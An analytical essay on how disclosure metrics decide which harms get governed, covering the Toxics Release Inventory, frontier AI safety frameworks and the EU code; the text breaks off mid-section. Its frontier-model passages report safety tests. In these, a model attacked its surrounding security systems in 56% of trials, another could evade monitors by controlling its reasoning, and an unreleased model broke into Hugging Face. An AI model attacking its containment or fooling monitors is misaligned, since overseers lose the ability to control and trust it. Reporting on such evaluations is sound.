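# How the choice of reported metrics determines which AI harms get governed

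## How disclosure rules work and where their choices lie

A disclosure regime is a set of rules or customs under which an organisation reports specified facts to the public or to a regulator. Companies that build artificial intelligence publish test scores, safety policies and sometimes the electricity used to produce a single answer. Laws require some of this, and companies publish the rest because customers and competitors have come to expect it. Disclosure regimes are much older than AI. In the United States, as Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) recount in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Congress required accurate labelling of food ingredients in 1906, and in 1933 and 1934 it made companies that sold stock reveal their earnings and liabilities. Later regimes covered toxic pollution, campaign money, school results and restaurant hygiene. Every regime covers some facts and leaves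 out others, and scholars disagree about how much those choices matter. Some hold that the choice of what to measure decides which harms institutions can deal with, while others think that politics decides this and that the choice of measurements follows from it.

A metric is a defined quantity with a procedure for measuring it, such as tonnes emitted or the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly. Often people have no such procedure for what they care about, so they report a proxy, which is an easily measured quantity that they think tracks it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer who wants a tool for hiring or promotion. Nobody can observe "employee quality" directly, so the employer uses past salary instead, and then has to define that too, perhaps as the average over the last three years. Because pay already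 differs by sex and race, the tool will rate the worse-paid groups as worse employees, even if its calculations are correct. Such mismatches can also hide a harm altogether. A blind spot is a harm that a disclosure regime cannot register because of the metrics its designers chose.

Rules about AI often refer to training compute and inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers who set a threshold in FLOP are using compute as a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It happens every time somebody types a question, so an energy figure for training doesn't show how much energy daily use takes.

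A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests and limits (a system card does the same for a whole product). *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards of one or two pages, with separate results for groups such as men and women or people of different skin types. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set capability levels. These policies typically consist of if-then commitments to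 add a certain safeguard if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

### The path from a harm to a rule

People make a series of choices before a harm appears as a number that anyone acts on. In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers a million questions a month about medicine doses. It gets 1% of the 950,000 English questions wrong and 20% of the 50,000 Portuguese questions wrong, which makes 9,500 wrong answers in English and 10,000 in Portuguese. Choices at any of seven points can keep the Portuguese errors out of the numbers that people act on.

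1. Lawmakers name the harm. Suppose their list covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wrong doses are not on it, and nobody has to look for them.
2. Lawmakers decide who reports. The duty begins at a reporting threshold, the size or quantity above which a company must report, and here the threshold is an amount of training compute. The chatbot runs on a small model that falls below it.
3. An agency designs the form. It has a box for accuracy and no box for language.
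4. Somebody draws the measurement boundary, the line between what a reported figure counts and what it leaves out. If the figure covers the model as its developer ships it, it omits the pharmacy's own drug database, and the faulty Portuguese entries may be in there. The choice of functional unit matters as well. This is the unit of work to which a figure refers, such as one prompt or one task delegated to an agent. With one prompt as the unit, a mistake that builds up over ten messages does not count.
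5. Somebody picks the statistic or the test. Averaged over all million answers, the chatbot is 98% accurate. A test written only in English would give 99%.
6. The company publishes the result. It does so once a year, in a long document, and by then it has replaced the model.
7. Somebody acts on the result, or doesn't. A customer who reads the document may have no other pharmacy nearby. A regulator who reads it may have no power to order a repair.

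At most of these points, a careful reader can at least notice that a figure is missing. A bad average is worse because it leaves a reassuring figure behind. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges rejected the claim, noting that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white women and the Black factory workers were men. Both counts were accurate, but a count of Black women would have shown the problem.

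A test can fail in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues also note that crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Further tests with the old dummies would not have produced that evidence.

Once information is published, disclosure works through what Fung and colleagues call the "action cycle". Users must notice the information, understand it and change what they do, and then the organisation that disclosed it must notice the change and respond in a way that serves the policy. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, which began in 1997, complete this cycle. An inspector scores each restaurant on a 100-point checklist, and the restaurant displays the resulting A, B or C in its window, where people see it as they decide where to eat. Researchers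 found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped significantly.

Hospital report cards have done much worse. Hospital visits are often unplanned, insurance and distance limit patients' choice, and most patients say in surveys that they ignore the cards. For harms such as pollution, the response is more collective. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) identifies a further weakness in that response, which is that the third parties who act on the figures may have different aims from the people they claim to represent.

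### Three degrees of being governed

"Governed" can mean three things, and arguments about metrics often switch between these meanings. At the lowest degree, a company reports a figure for a harm to the public or a regulator, and nothing more has to happen. At the next, a rule requires the company to address the harm itself. At the highest, an authority enforces that rule by checking what the company has done, and it can penalise the company.

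Fung and colleagues explain the gap between reporting and duty by comparing disclosure rules with safety standards. A safety standard clearly specifies whether a company should change its practices, when, and sometimes how. A disclosure rule specifies none of this and relies on other people's reactions to put pressure on the company. Fox (2007) argues in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* that access to information does not automatically produce answerability, the ability to demand an explanation from those responsible, and that answerability does not automatically produce sanctions.

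The highest degree is still rare in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment uses public information up to the end of August 2026, so it covers arrangements that governments have made visible, but does not show how well they work. The 24 countries are also not representative of the rest of the world.

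The claim that metrics determine which harms get governed is close to a truism if "governed" only means "reported as a figure", since nobody can report a figure without some way of arriving at it. The claim is more interesting, and much harder to establish, if "governed" means subject to duties and enforcement.

### Does measurement or politics come first?

The view that the choice of metrics determines what gets governed grew out of the history and sociology of numbers. James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), described how governments simplified forests, land and even surnames into forms that officials could record and tax. Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argued that officials turn to numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgment. Espeland and Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), examined commensuration, the comparison of different things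 by a common metric, as when a league table ranks two very different schools by their exam results. They analyse commensuration as a form of power, and they treat insisting that something is incommensurable, and so refusing to compare it, as a political act too.

Classification has to come before any of this. In their review *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) write that measurement depends on negotiated agreement about what to measure, and that measurements can then produce new classes. They also caution against unifying accounts of quantification, which is a reason to be wary of any general law about what metrics do.

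Jacobs applies the argument to AI. Institutions care about things that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, quality or risk, so somebody has to define them and tie the definitions to available data. That happens early, usually as technical work and out of public sight, and everyone who comes later works with the result. She concludes that measurement is already a hidden form of governance. In The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, she and Deirdre Mulligan describe software that sorts public comments on a draft regulation by "relevance". Whoever defines relevance largely decides which comments officials follow up and which they ignore.

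Another example is a commercial system that scores teachers by changes in their students' test results. One teacher's score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year, which is hard to explain if the score measures something as stable as teaching ability. Such scores can still influence decisions about whom to fire.

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco write in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that "measurement constitutes what becomes governable", because categories organise behaviour as well as describing it. They argue that a single score hides trade-offs, because a model can become safer and less transparent at once without the total showing it. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and propose that oversight bodies keep their own instruments under review.

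The claim about what becomes governable is less secure than the rest of their essay, because they propose it as a subject for social scientists to examine but assume it is true. Jacobs and Mulligan's examples have a related limit. A school district that buys teacher scores has already decided to judge its teachers, so the example shows how a metric influences the way a district judges teachers but cannot show why it decided to judge them.

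The rival view rests on that earlier stage. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Full Disclosure* by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, draws on fifteen American disclosure policies, many of which followed a crisis. Accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led to new financial reporting rules. Deaths from microbes in drinking water led to disclosure about water safety, and the chemical disaster at Bhopal, in India, led to the reporting of toxic releases in the United States. Legislators bargained over the details only after these crises.

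Those bargains shaped the metrics. When Congress required nutrition labels, it exempted restaurants and fast-food outlets after industry pressure, and fresh meat after pressure from groups such as cattle producers, even though red meat was among the largest sources of the fats linked to heart disease. The chapter explains this pattern using the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that the few companies that bear the cost of disclosure organise against it, while the millions of people who each benefit a little don't organise to support it. Thresholds can also become stricter when the public is alarmed. After a wave of mergers ended in a collapse of share prices, a 1968 law required disclosure of cash offers that would change the ownership of more than 10% of a company's stock, and two years later Congress lowered the figure to 5%.

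Weil and colleagues give another reason to doubt that metrics come first. They write that policymakers must look for other approaches where no agreed metric exists, and they point to standards as a way to secure particular safety practices. The lack of a metric may therefore lead a government to choose a firmer rule instead of disclosure.

The political account also has a gap, because the history of disclosure laws mostly covers harms that somebody noticed. Bhopal killed thousands of people in one place, so the harm was obvious without statistics. A slow harm spread over many people who never meet may need to be counted before it can become a crisis. This is a concern for AI, where Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited for most risks.

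Unmeasured harms are therefore the best test of the two views. If measurement decides which harms get governed, we would expect no duties or enforcement for these harms until somebody builds a metric. We would also expect a change to a threshold or a boundary to alter what regulators do, even without a new scandal. If politics decides, we would expect a harm with visible victims to get rules while the data are still poor, and a well-measured harm with no organised constituency to be reported year after year without being regulated.

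In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it urged that hospitals disclose serious errors to the public. Effective disclosure did not follow. The 2007 chapter blames lobbying by groups representing doctors and hospitals. The first reason given in the 2004 paper is the metric, because telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome can take a long investigation and expert judgment. Fung, Graham and Weil helped write both, and the case gives no way to choose between the two explanations.

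## How published figures change conduct: the Toxics Release Inventory

Toxic pollution is a better test of how measurement changes conduct than medical errors, because the United States never built an effective system for disclosing medical errors. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) that nobody in the United States tracked toxic emissions until 1987, when factories had to start reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency published each factory's figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), but the reporting law did not require anyone to pollute less. Emissions fell steeply after the TRI began, though researchers still disagree about how much of the fall it caused.

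### From Bhopal to the first totals

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal accidentally released 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate. Lori Snyder, in a workshop paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), reports an estimated 2,000 dead and 100,000 injured. Soon after, a pesticide release in West Virginia hospitalized 150 people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which set up emergency response systems in towns across the country.

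The inventory was a last-minute addition to that act. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), a few senators negotiated it while EPA and most environmental groups took little interest. They saw publishing information as weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties. Yet regulators had made little use of their existing powers over toxic chemicals. By 1986 they had completed test rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had restricted only one class as an unreasonable risk. The inventory had little to do with accidents like Bhopal, because it mainly covered routine releases, which were generally intentional and legal.

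EPA announced the first results, for 1987, on 19 June 1989. Four years earlier, Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. He later said that industry "went haywire" and called the figure paranoid. The companies' own reports came to 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times his estimate. Graham and Miller write that these totals added momentum to the debate over pollution law and strengthened the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. A disaster had led to the measurement, as the political account of disclosure predicts, and the measurement then helped bring about stricter rules for a slower kind of harm.

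### What a factory had to report

Under the original rules, a manufacturing plant with 10 or more full-time employees had to file a form if it manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds of one. For each chemical, it reported how many pounds it released into air, water, land and underground wells. Every plant used the same form every year, so for the first time outsiders could compare plants and follow each one over time. Executives had to add up the numbers and sign the reports, and some had never before looked at their company's national total.

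The thresholds are based on how much of a chemical a plant uses, but the plant reports how much escapes. A plant that used 9,000 pounds of a cleaning solvent and let all of it evaporate would not have to file, while one that used 11,000 pounds and released only five pounds would.

The choice of chemicals was somewhat arbitrary. The list's framers merged two lists that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own states, which gave them about 300 substances. Manufacturers did not have to report a chemical missing from both lists, however poisonous it was, so they could shorten their reports by switching to unlisted chemicals.

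Limiting the inventory to manufacturing left out even more. Government reports at the time attributed most toxic air pollution to vehicles and small businesses, neither of which had to report. Mines and power stations didn't have to report until 1998. In 1999, as Graham and Miller show, 108 metal mines reported 4.0 billion pounds of releases, while about 20,700 manufacturing plants reported 2.3 billion. The industries that had reported from the start made up only about 30% of the new total.

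In another concession, Congress let companies estimate releases instead of monitoring them, and choose among several ways of estimating. When the pulp and paper industry's trade association adopted new methods for 1994, reported methanol emissions rose tenfold at some plants. Industry groups repeatedly defeated proposals to make plants report how much of each chemical they used, arguing that this would add paperwork and expose trade secrets.

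The government has since widened most of these limits. It added federal facilities in 1994 and nearly 300 chemicals in 1995. It cut the reporting threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, so a plant handling a hundredth of the old quantity of lead might have to report. By January 2026, the list had grown to 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026). The following month, EPA (2026) added another of the long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, also with a 100-pound threshold, under a process Congress created in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. Each expansion raises the national total even if no plant pollutes more, so analysts have to leave out the additions when they measure trends.

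### A total that falls while the danger grows

The inventory adds up pounds, but a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. To account for this, EPA also calculates a hazard total by multiplying the pounds of each chemical by a toxicity weight and adding up the results (EPA, *Hazard Trend*, 2021). The two totals can move in opposite directions. Suppose a factory releases solvent A, with a weight of 1, and metal compound B, with a weight of 5,000. If it releases 1,000 fewer pounds of A but one more pound of B, its total pounds fall by 999 while its hazard total rises by 4,000.

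| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent A (pounds) | 100,000 | 60,000 | −40% |
| Compound B (pounds) | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total pounds | 100,100 | 60,150 | −40% |
| Toxicity-weighted total | 600,000 | 810,000 | +35% |

The factory would rank lower on a list of the biggest polluters even though its releases had become more dangerous. If it also used less of compound B than the reporting threshold, B would not appear on its form, and nobody outside the factory could redo the calculation.

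Nationally, the simple total in pounds has mostly understated the improvement. Between 2007 and 2019, the pounds in EPA's calculation fell by 40%, while the toxicity-weighted total fell by 66%. But a few plants can change the weighted total substantially. EPA's *Hazard Trend in the 2015 TRI National Analysis* (2017) attributes a rise between 2005 and 2007 mainly to chromium released into the air, and much of a later fall came from chromium cuts at three facilities.

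These comparisons leave out land disposal. Plants reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases for 2023, and EPA attributes about two-thirds of that to land disposal, largely by metal mines. Total releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, and the largest contributor was a drop in land disposal by mines, according to EPA's *Trends in Releases*. The headline total therefore mostly reflects mining and is a poor measure of what factories put into the air.

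Weighting by toxicity still doesn't show how much of a chemical anyone breathes or drinks. Snyder points out that a pound released in rural Oklahoma may do different harm from a pound released in Manhattan. EPA therefore calculates a third figure, a risk score that accounts for where chemicals travel and how many people live nearby. EPA's *Hazard and Risk-Screening Trend* records that the score fell by 24% between 2013 and 2022. The agency uses the score only for comparisons and says that it does not describe actual risks to health. The toxicity weights also leave out short-term exposure, the kind that killed people at Bhopal, because EPA bases them on the effects of long-term exposure on human health.

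Exposure can remain high in some places while national figures improve. EPA names ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, among the chemicals behind the largest decreases in hazard between 2013 and 2022. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, sampled the air at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas, and found five-day averages of 50, 75 and 172 parts per trillion. EPA's upper limit of acceptable lifetime cancer risk, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to 11 parts per trillion. Five days of samples cannot establish what people breathe over a lifetime, but readings 4 to 16 times that concentration are a good reason to keep measuring. Communities have also relied on separate EPA estimates of cancer risk from air pollution. Those estimates were missing in 2026, as Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*.

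### How much of the fall was real

Manufacturers' reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only chemicals that stayed on the inventory's list throughout. Graham and Miller calculate a drop of 37% in the first five years and only 10% in the next five. They attribute the faster early drop partly to annual lists of top polluters, because executives wanted their companies off the list before the next one came out. Companies could do that quickly by changing their cleaning and maintenance or making simple substitutions of one chemical for another. Redesigning a product or a process took longer and cost more.

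Some of the reductions happened only on paper. A plant could report an activity as recycling one year, then call it "in-process recovery" the next and no longer have to report it. Graham and Miller cite a study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 that traced half of the reductions to such changes. Between 1991 and 1999, manufacturers' total toxic waste, which includes what they recycle and treat as well as what they release, rose by 5%. Their production rose by 48%, so they generated less waste per unit of output.

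The thresholds can also make releases appear to fall when they haven't. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 11,000 pounds to 9,000 stops reporting, and its releases then count as zero in national totals. Snyder estimated the size of this error in Massachusetts, where the state requires plants to report their use of each chemical and gives them the option to explain why they stopped reporting one. About a third did. She used their answers to predict the other plants' reasons, then estimated the missing releases under several assumptions. If every plant that fell below the threshold kept releasing its last reported amount indefinitely, about 40% of the state's apparent decline would be an artefact.

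That is deliberately a worst case, and the true share is probably smaller. The missing releases also made the kind of rankings that newspapers and campaigners used to shame companies less reliable. When Snyder sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, the missing releases could put a plant in the wrong group as often as 45% of the time.

### Did investors punish polluters?

If disclosure works through markets, share prices should fall when investors learn that a company pollutes more than they thought. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), and Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information As Regulation* (1997), tested this with event studies. In an event study, researchers predict a company's return on the day of an announcement from how its shares usually move with the market. The actual return minus the predicted one is the "abnormal" return. Both studies found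 that companies in the inventory had significant negative abnormal returns on the day it was published.

Bui found a flaw in the statistics. The standard calculation assumes that each company's abnormal return is independent of the others, but EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so anything else that moved those shares that day would have moved many of them together. With 50 companies and a correlation of only 0.1 between their abnormal returns, for example, the true standard error of the average is about 2.4 times the standard estimate.

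In her own data on oil companies, those that reported to the inventory had an average abnormal return of −0.7% on the first announcement day in 1989, with a standard error of 0.3%, which looks significant. She then grouped the companies into a single portfolio, which deals with the problem, and looked at 50 days around the yearly announcements. Returns differed significantly from zero on four of those days, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and two of the four returns were positive. This makes the earlier results much less convincing, though it does not show that investors in other industries ignored the figures.

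Work by Michael Toffel, Glen Dowell and Anil Doshi gives another reason to doubt that share prices were the main reason plants improved. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Toffel and Dowell describe how the three used an expansion of the chemical list to see which plants improved most once they had to report. Privately held plants improved more than plants owned by publicly traded companies. Plants near their headquarters or near others with the same owner also improved more, perhaps because they had access to more expertise or a greater local reputation to protect. Large plants lagged behind small ones only where there were few other establishments nearby, which suggests that a dominant local employer can resist pressure from its neighbours.

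### What happened when more plants had to report

No figures exist from before the inventory or for plants that never had to file, so researchers cannot compare factories that disclosed with factories that didn't. *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure* (Bennear, Baker and colleagues, 2008) instead uses expansions of the rules, comparing releases that were newly covered with releases that plants were already reporting. If the two would otherwise have followed parallel trends, any extra fall in the newly covered releases is the effect of disclosure.

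The researchers found hardly any improvement. For the chemicals added to the list in 1995, the difference was usually not statistically significant, though a couple of industries showed a small improvement. Under the lower thresholds for mercury and lead, plants that had to report mercury for the first time showed no significant difference from those already reporting it. For lead, the difference was often significant, but releases at the new reporters rose relative to the others. The researchers also often found a relative rise when they compared lead and mercury with other chemicals at the same plant.

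The researchers labelled these results preliminary, and such a test might miss a real effect for several reasons. A plant that already reported ten chemicals may have made its cheap improvements before the eleventh joined the list. Small users of lead may differ from large ones in ways that affect the trend. The shock of 1989 could have been a one-off that no later expansion can reproduce. Still, the results count against the idea that companies reliably reduce a number when they are required to publish it.

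### Regulators as the missing step

The effect of the figures may depend on who is there to use them. In the same EPA workshop volume as Snyder, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan compared states using reports from 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. The strongest predictor of how many plants cut their releases, relative to how many increased them, was the share of residents who belonged to conservation groups. This is consistent with campaigners putting pressure on companies, but states with many conservationists may also have stricter regulators, and a comparison of states cannot separate the two effects. They also cite a survey from the early 1990s in which the two reasons plants gave most often for cutting releases were regulatory compliance and their employees' health.

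Bui looked at regulators more directly, using data on individual oil refineries from 1987 to 1995. Refineries suit the study because crude oil makes up more than 90% of their input, so they have little room to swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one. Their reported toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995 even though industry output grew, and she concludes that the overall clean-up was real.

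Bui then compared refineries under different rules. Refineries in areas that failed national air-quality standards for ordinary pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, faced much stricter controls on those pollutants. They also released less toxic pollution, by 2.6 pounds a year per barrel of daily capacity, compared with an average of 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also had modestly lower toxic air emissions. A one-standard-deviation increase in spending went with a fall of 2.7% to 7.5%. Bui concludes that much of the reduction was a by-product of conventional regulation and that people have given the inventory too much credit.

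State policy made an even larger difference. Some states set targets for cutting the releases in the inventory by 10% to 70%. After a state adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries. Refineries in states that added only further reporting, technical advice or grants were no cleaner than those in states that did nothing extra. States choose their own policies, so dirtier or cleaner states may have been more likely to adopt stricter rules. Bui checked for this and found no sign of it, but her results cover only one industry.

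Her two explanations, controls on ordinary air pollution and state targets, are hard to separate from disclosure. The inventory's first totals had helped win support for the 1990 amendments, which tightened many of those controls. The state targets covered the chemicals that the inventory counted, and a state could hardly have promised to halve its toxic releases without a count of them. Other states, however, had the same count and set no target. Disclosure was therefore probably a cause of the fall, but mostly an indirect one that depended on governments taking further action.

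## Which dangers are named: frontier safety frameworks and the EU code

A factory could leave a toxic chemical out of its Toxics Release Inventory report if the chemical was not on the government's list. AI developers also work from lists of dangers, and they wrote the first ones themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A company may work on dangers that its framework does not name, but the framework does not require it to.

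### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for listing a danger. There must be a plausible route from a model's capabilities to a severe harm. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also either take effect at once or be impossible to remedy.

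In April 2025 OpenAI decided that three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It set two capability levels for each. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must be in place during development.

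Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts. If the group decides that the model has reached a level, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

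On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

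Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how staff built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

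The safeguards were also tested. In one test, researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, refused 91.5% of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another, researchers planted opportunities for a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports one change for the worse: Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

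The cyber category changed what OpenAI did. As soon as the company thought Astra might be at the Critical level, it began to monitor every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it watches. Few companies would devote that much compute to a danger they were not tracking.

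But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the evidence and made the decision. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run for longer, and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether this met the requirement depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which only OpenAI could decide.

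The second cause of the pause was that, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Cyberattacks had long been on OpenAI's list of dangers, but a company may not monitor for a listed danger if it believes the model is too weak to cause it.

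### Three companies' lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out much the same steps under different names. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Staff run early-warning tests to see how close a model is to these levels. If it reaches a critical level for capabilities that people could misuse, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model to the public. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

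Anthropic relies more on long written risk reports, which work through one threat at a time. Since releasing Claude Opus 4.5, it has also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than that one.

OpenAI now has two frameworks, and their lists of dangers differ. One is the company's own framework. OpenAI published the other, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

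| Document | Dangers on the list | How the company grades them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels |
| OpenAI, legal framework (May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Three tiers each, but none for manipulation |
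| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical levels, with lower tracked levels for some |
| Anthropic, risk reports | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | A written assessment of each threat |

Discrimination, wrong medical advice and electricity use are on none of these lists. The companies work on some of these problems elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, studies bias in its products and their effects on users' emotional well-being, but it has not promised to hold a model back if either problem reaches a set level.

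In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories and made them a subject for research, even though it thinks they are likely to be "of substantially greater severity" than radiological ones. It explained that the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. In this case, the difficulty of measurement does seem to be part of the reason a very grave danger lost its tracked status.

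### The European Union's four mandatory risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law identifies these models mainly by training compute. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to carry out those duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign and follow the code can presume that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

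A provider has to look for systemic risks in two ways, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain. One is an open search. The provider considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them its model poses. The other is a fixed list of four risks that every covered provider must assess:

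- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The difference matters for a harm like discrimination. Suppose a company's model ranks job applicants lower when they have foreign-sounding names, and thousands of employers use it. The company should find this in its open search, because discrimination violates a fundamental right. But it can then conclude that the problem is not a systemic risk as the Act defines one and go no further, which it cannot do with biological weapons.

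The EU AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific" and reluctantly settle on the one that requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If an old model and a new one each wrongly reject 1,000 applicants in every million, the risk is no greater in the new model, so the discrimination fails this test however many people it hurts. Help with making a biological weapon meets the test if the new model gives much more of it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and an injury to somebody's dignity may have no obvious market effect. Hacker and colleagues argue for reading "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights, but they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

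The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on its fixed list of risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a further set of risks that companies were only asked to consider. Brando Benifei and other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the European Commission that protecting fundamental rights had become voluntary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. The final code kept the fixed list at four risks, without discrimination.

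Hacker and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms that are more likely now. The broader approach would have made providers' costs harder to predict. The researchers call the result a compromise and doubt that companies or the EU's AI Office will look much beyond the four named dangers. Their doubt is reasonable, but they offer no evidence yet of how signatories have handled the open search for other dangers.

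The episode fits the political account of disclosure better than the one that starts with metrics. Researchers had many ways to measure discrimination long before they had tests for loss of control, but discrimination still lost its place. The legal definition explains much of this, though, and its focus on the most advanced capabilities suits the dangers that AI companies were already testing for.

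### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

Persuasion is a useful test of how much listing a danger matters, because within six months one company added it to its list and another removed it.

Until April 2025 OpenAI rated each major model on its ability to persuade people. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium". That was one step below the level at which OpenAI's framework then blocked release. The new version of the framework dropped the persuasion category, along with the "low" and "medium" ratings for every danger. OpenAI explained that those ratings had played no practical part in its work.

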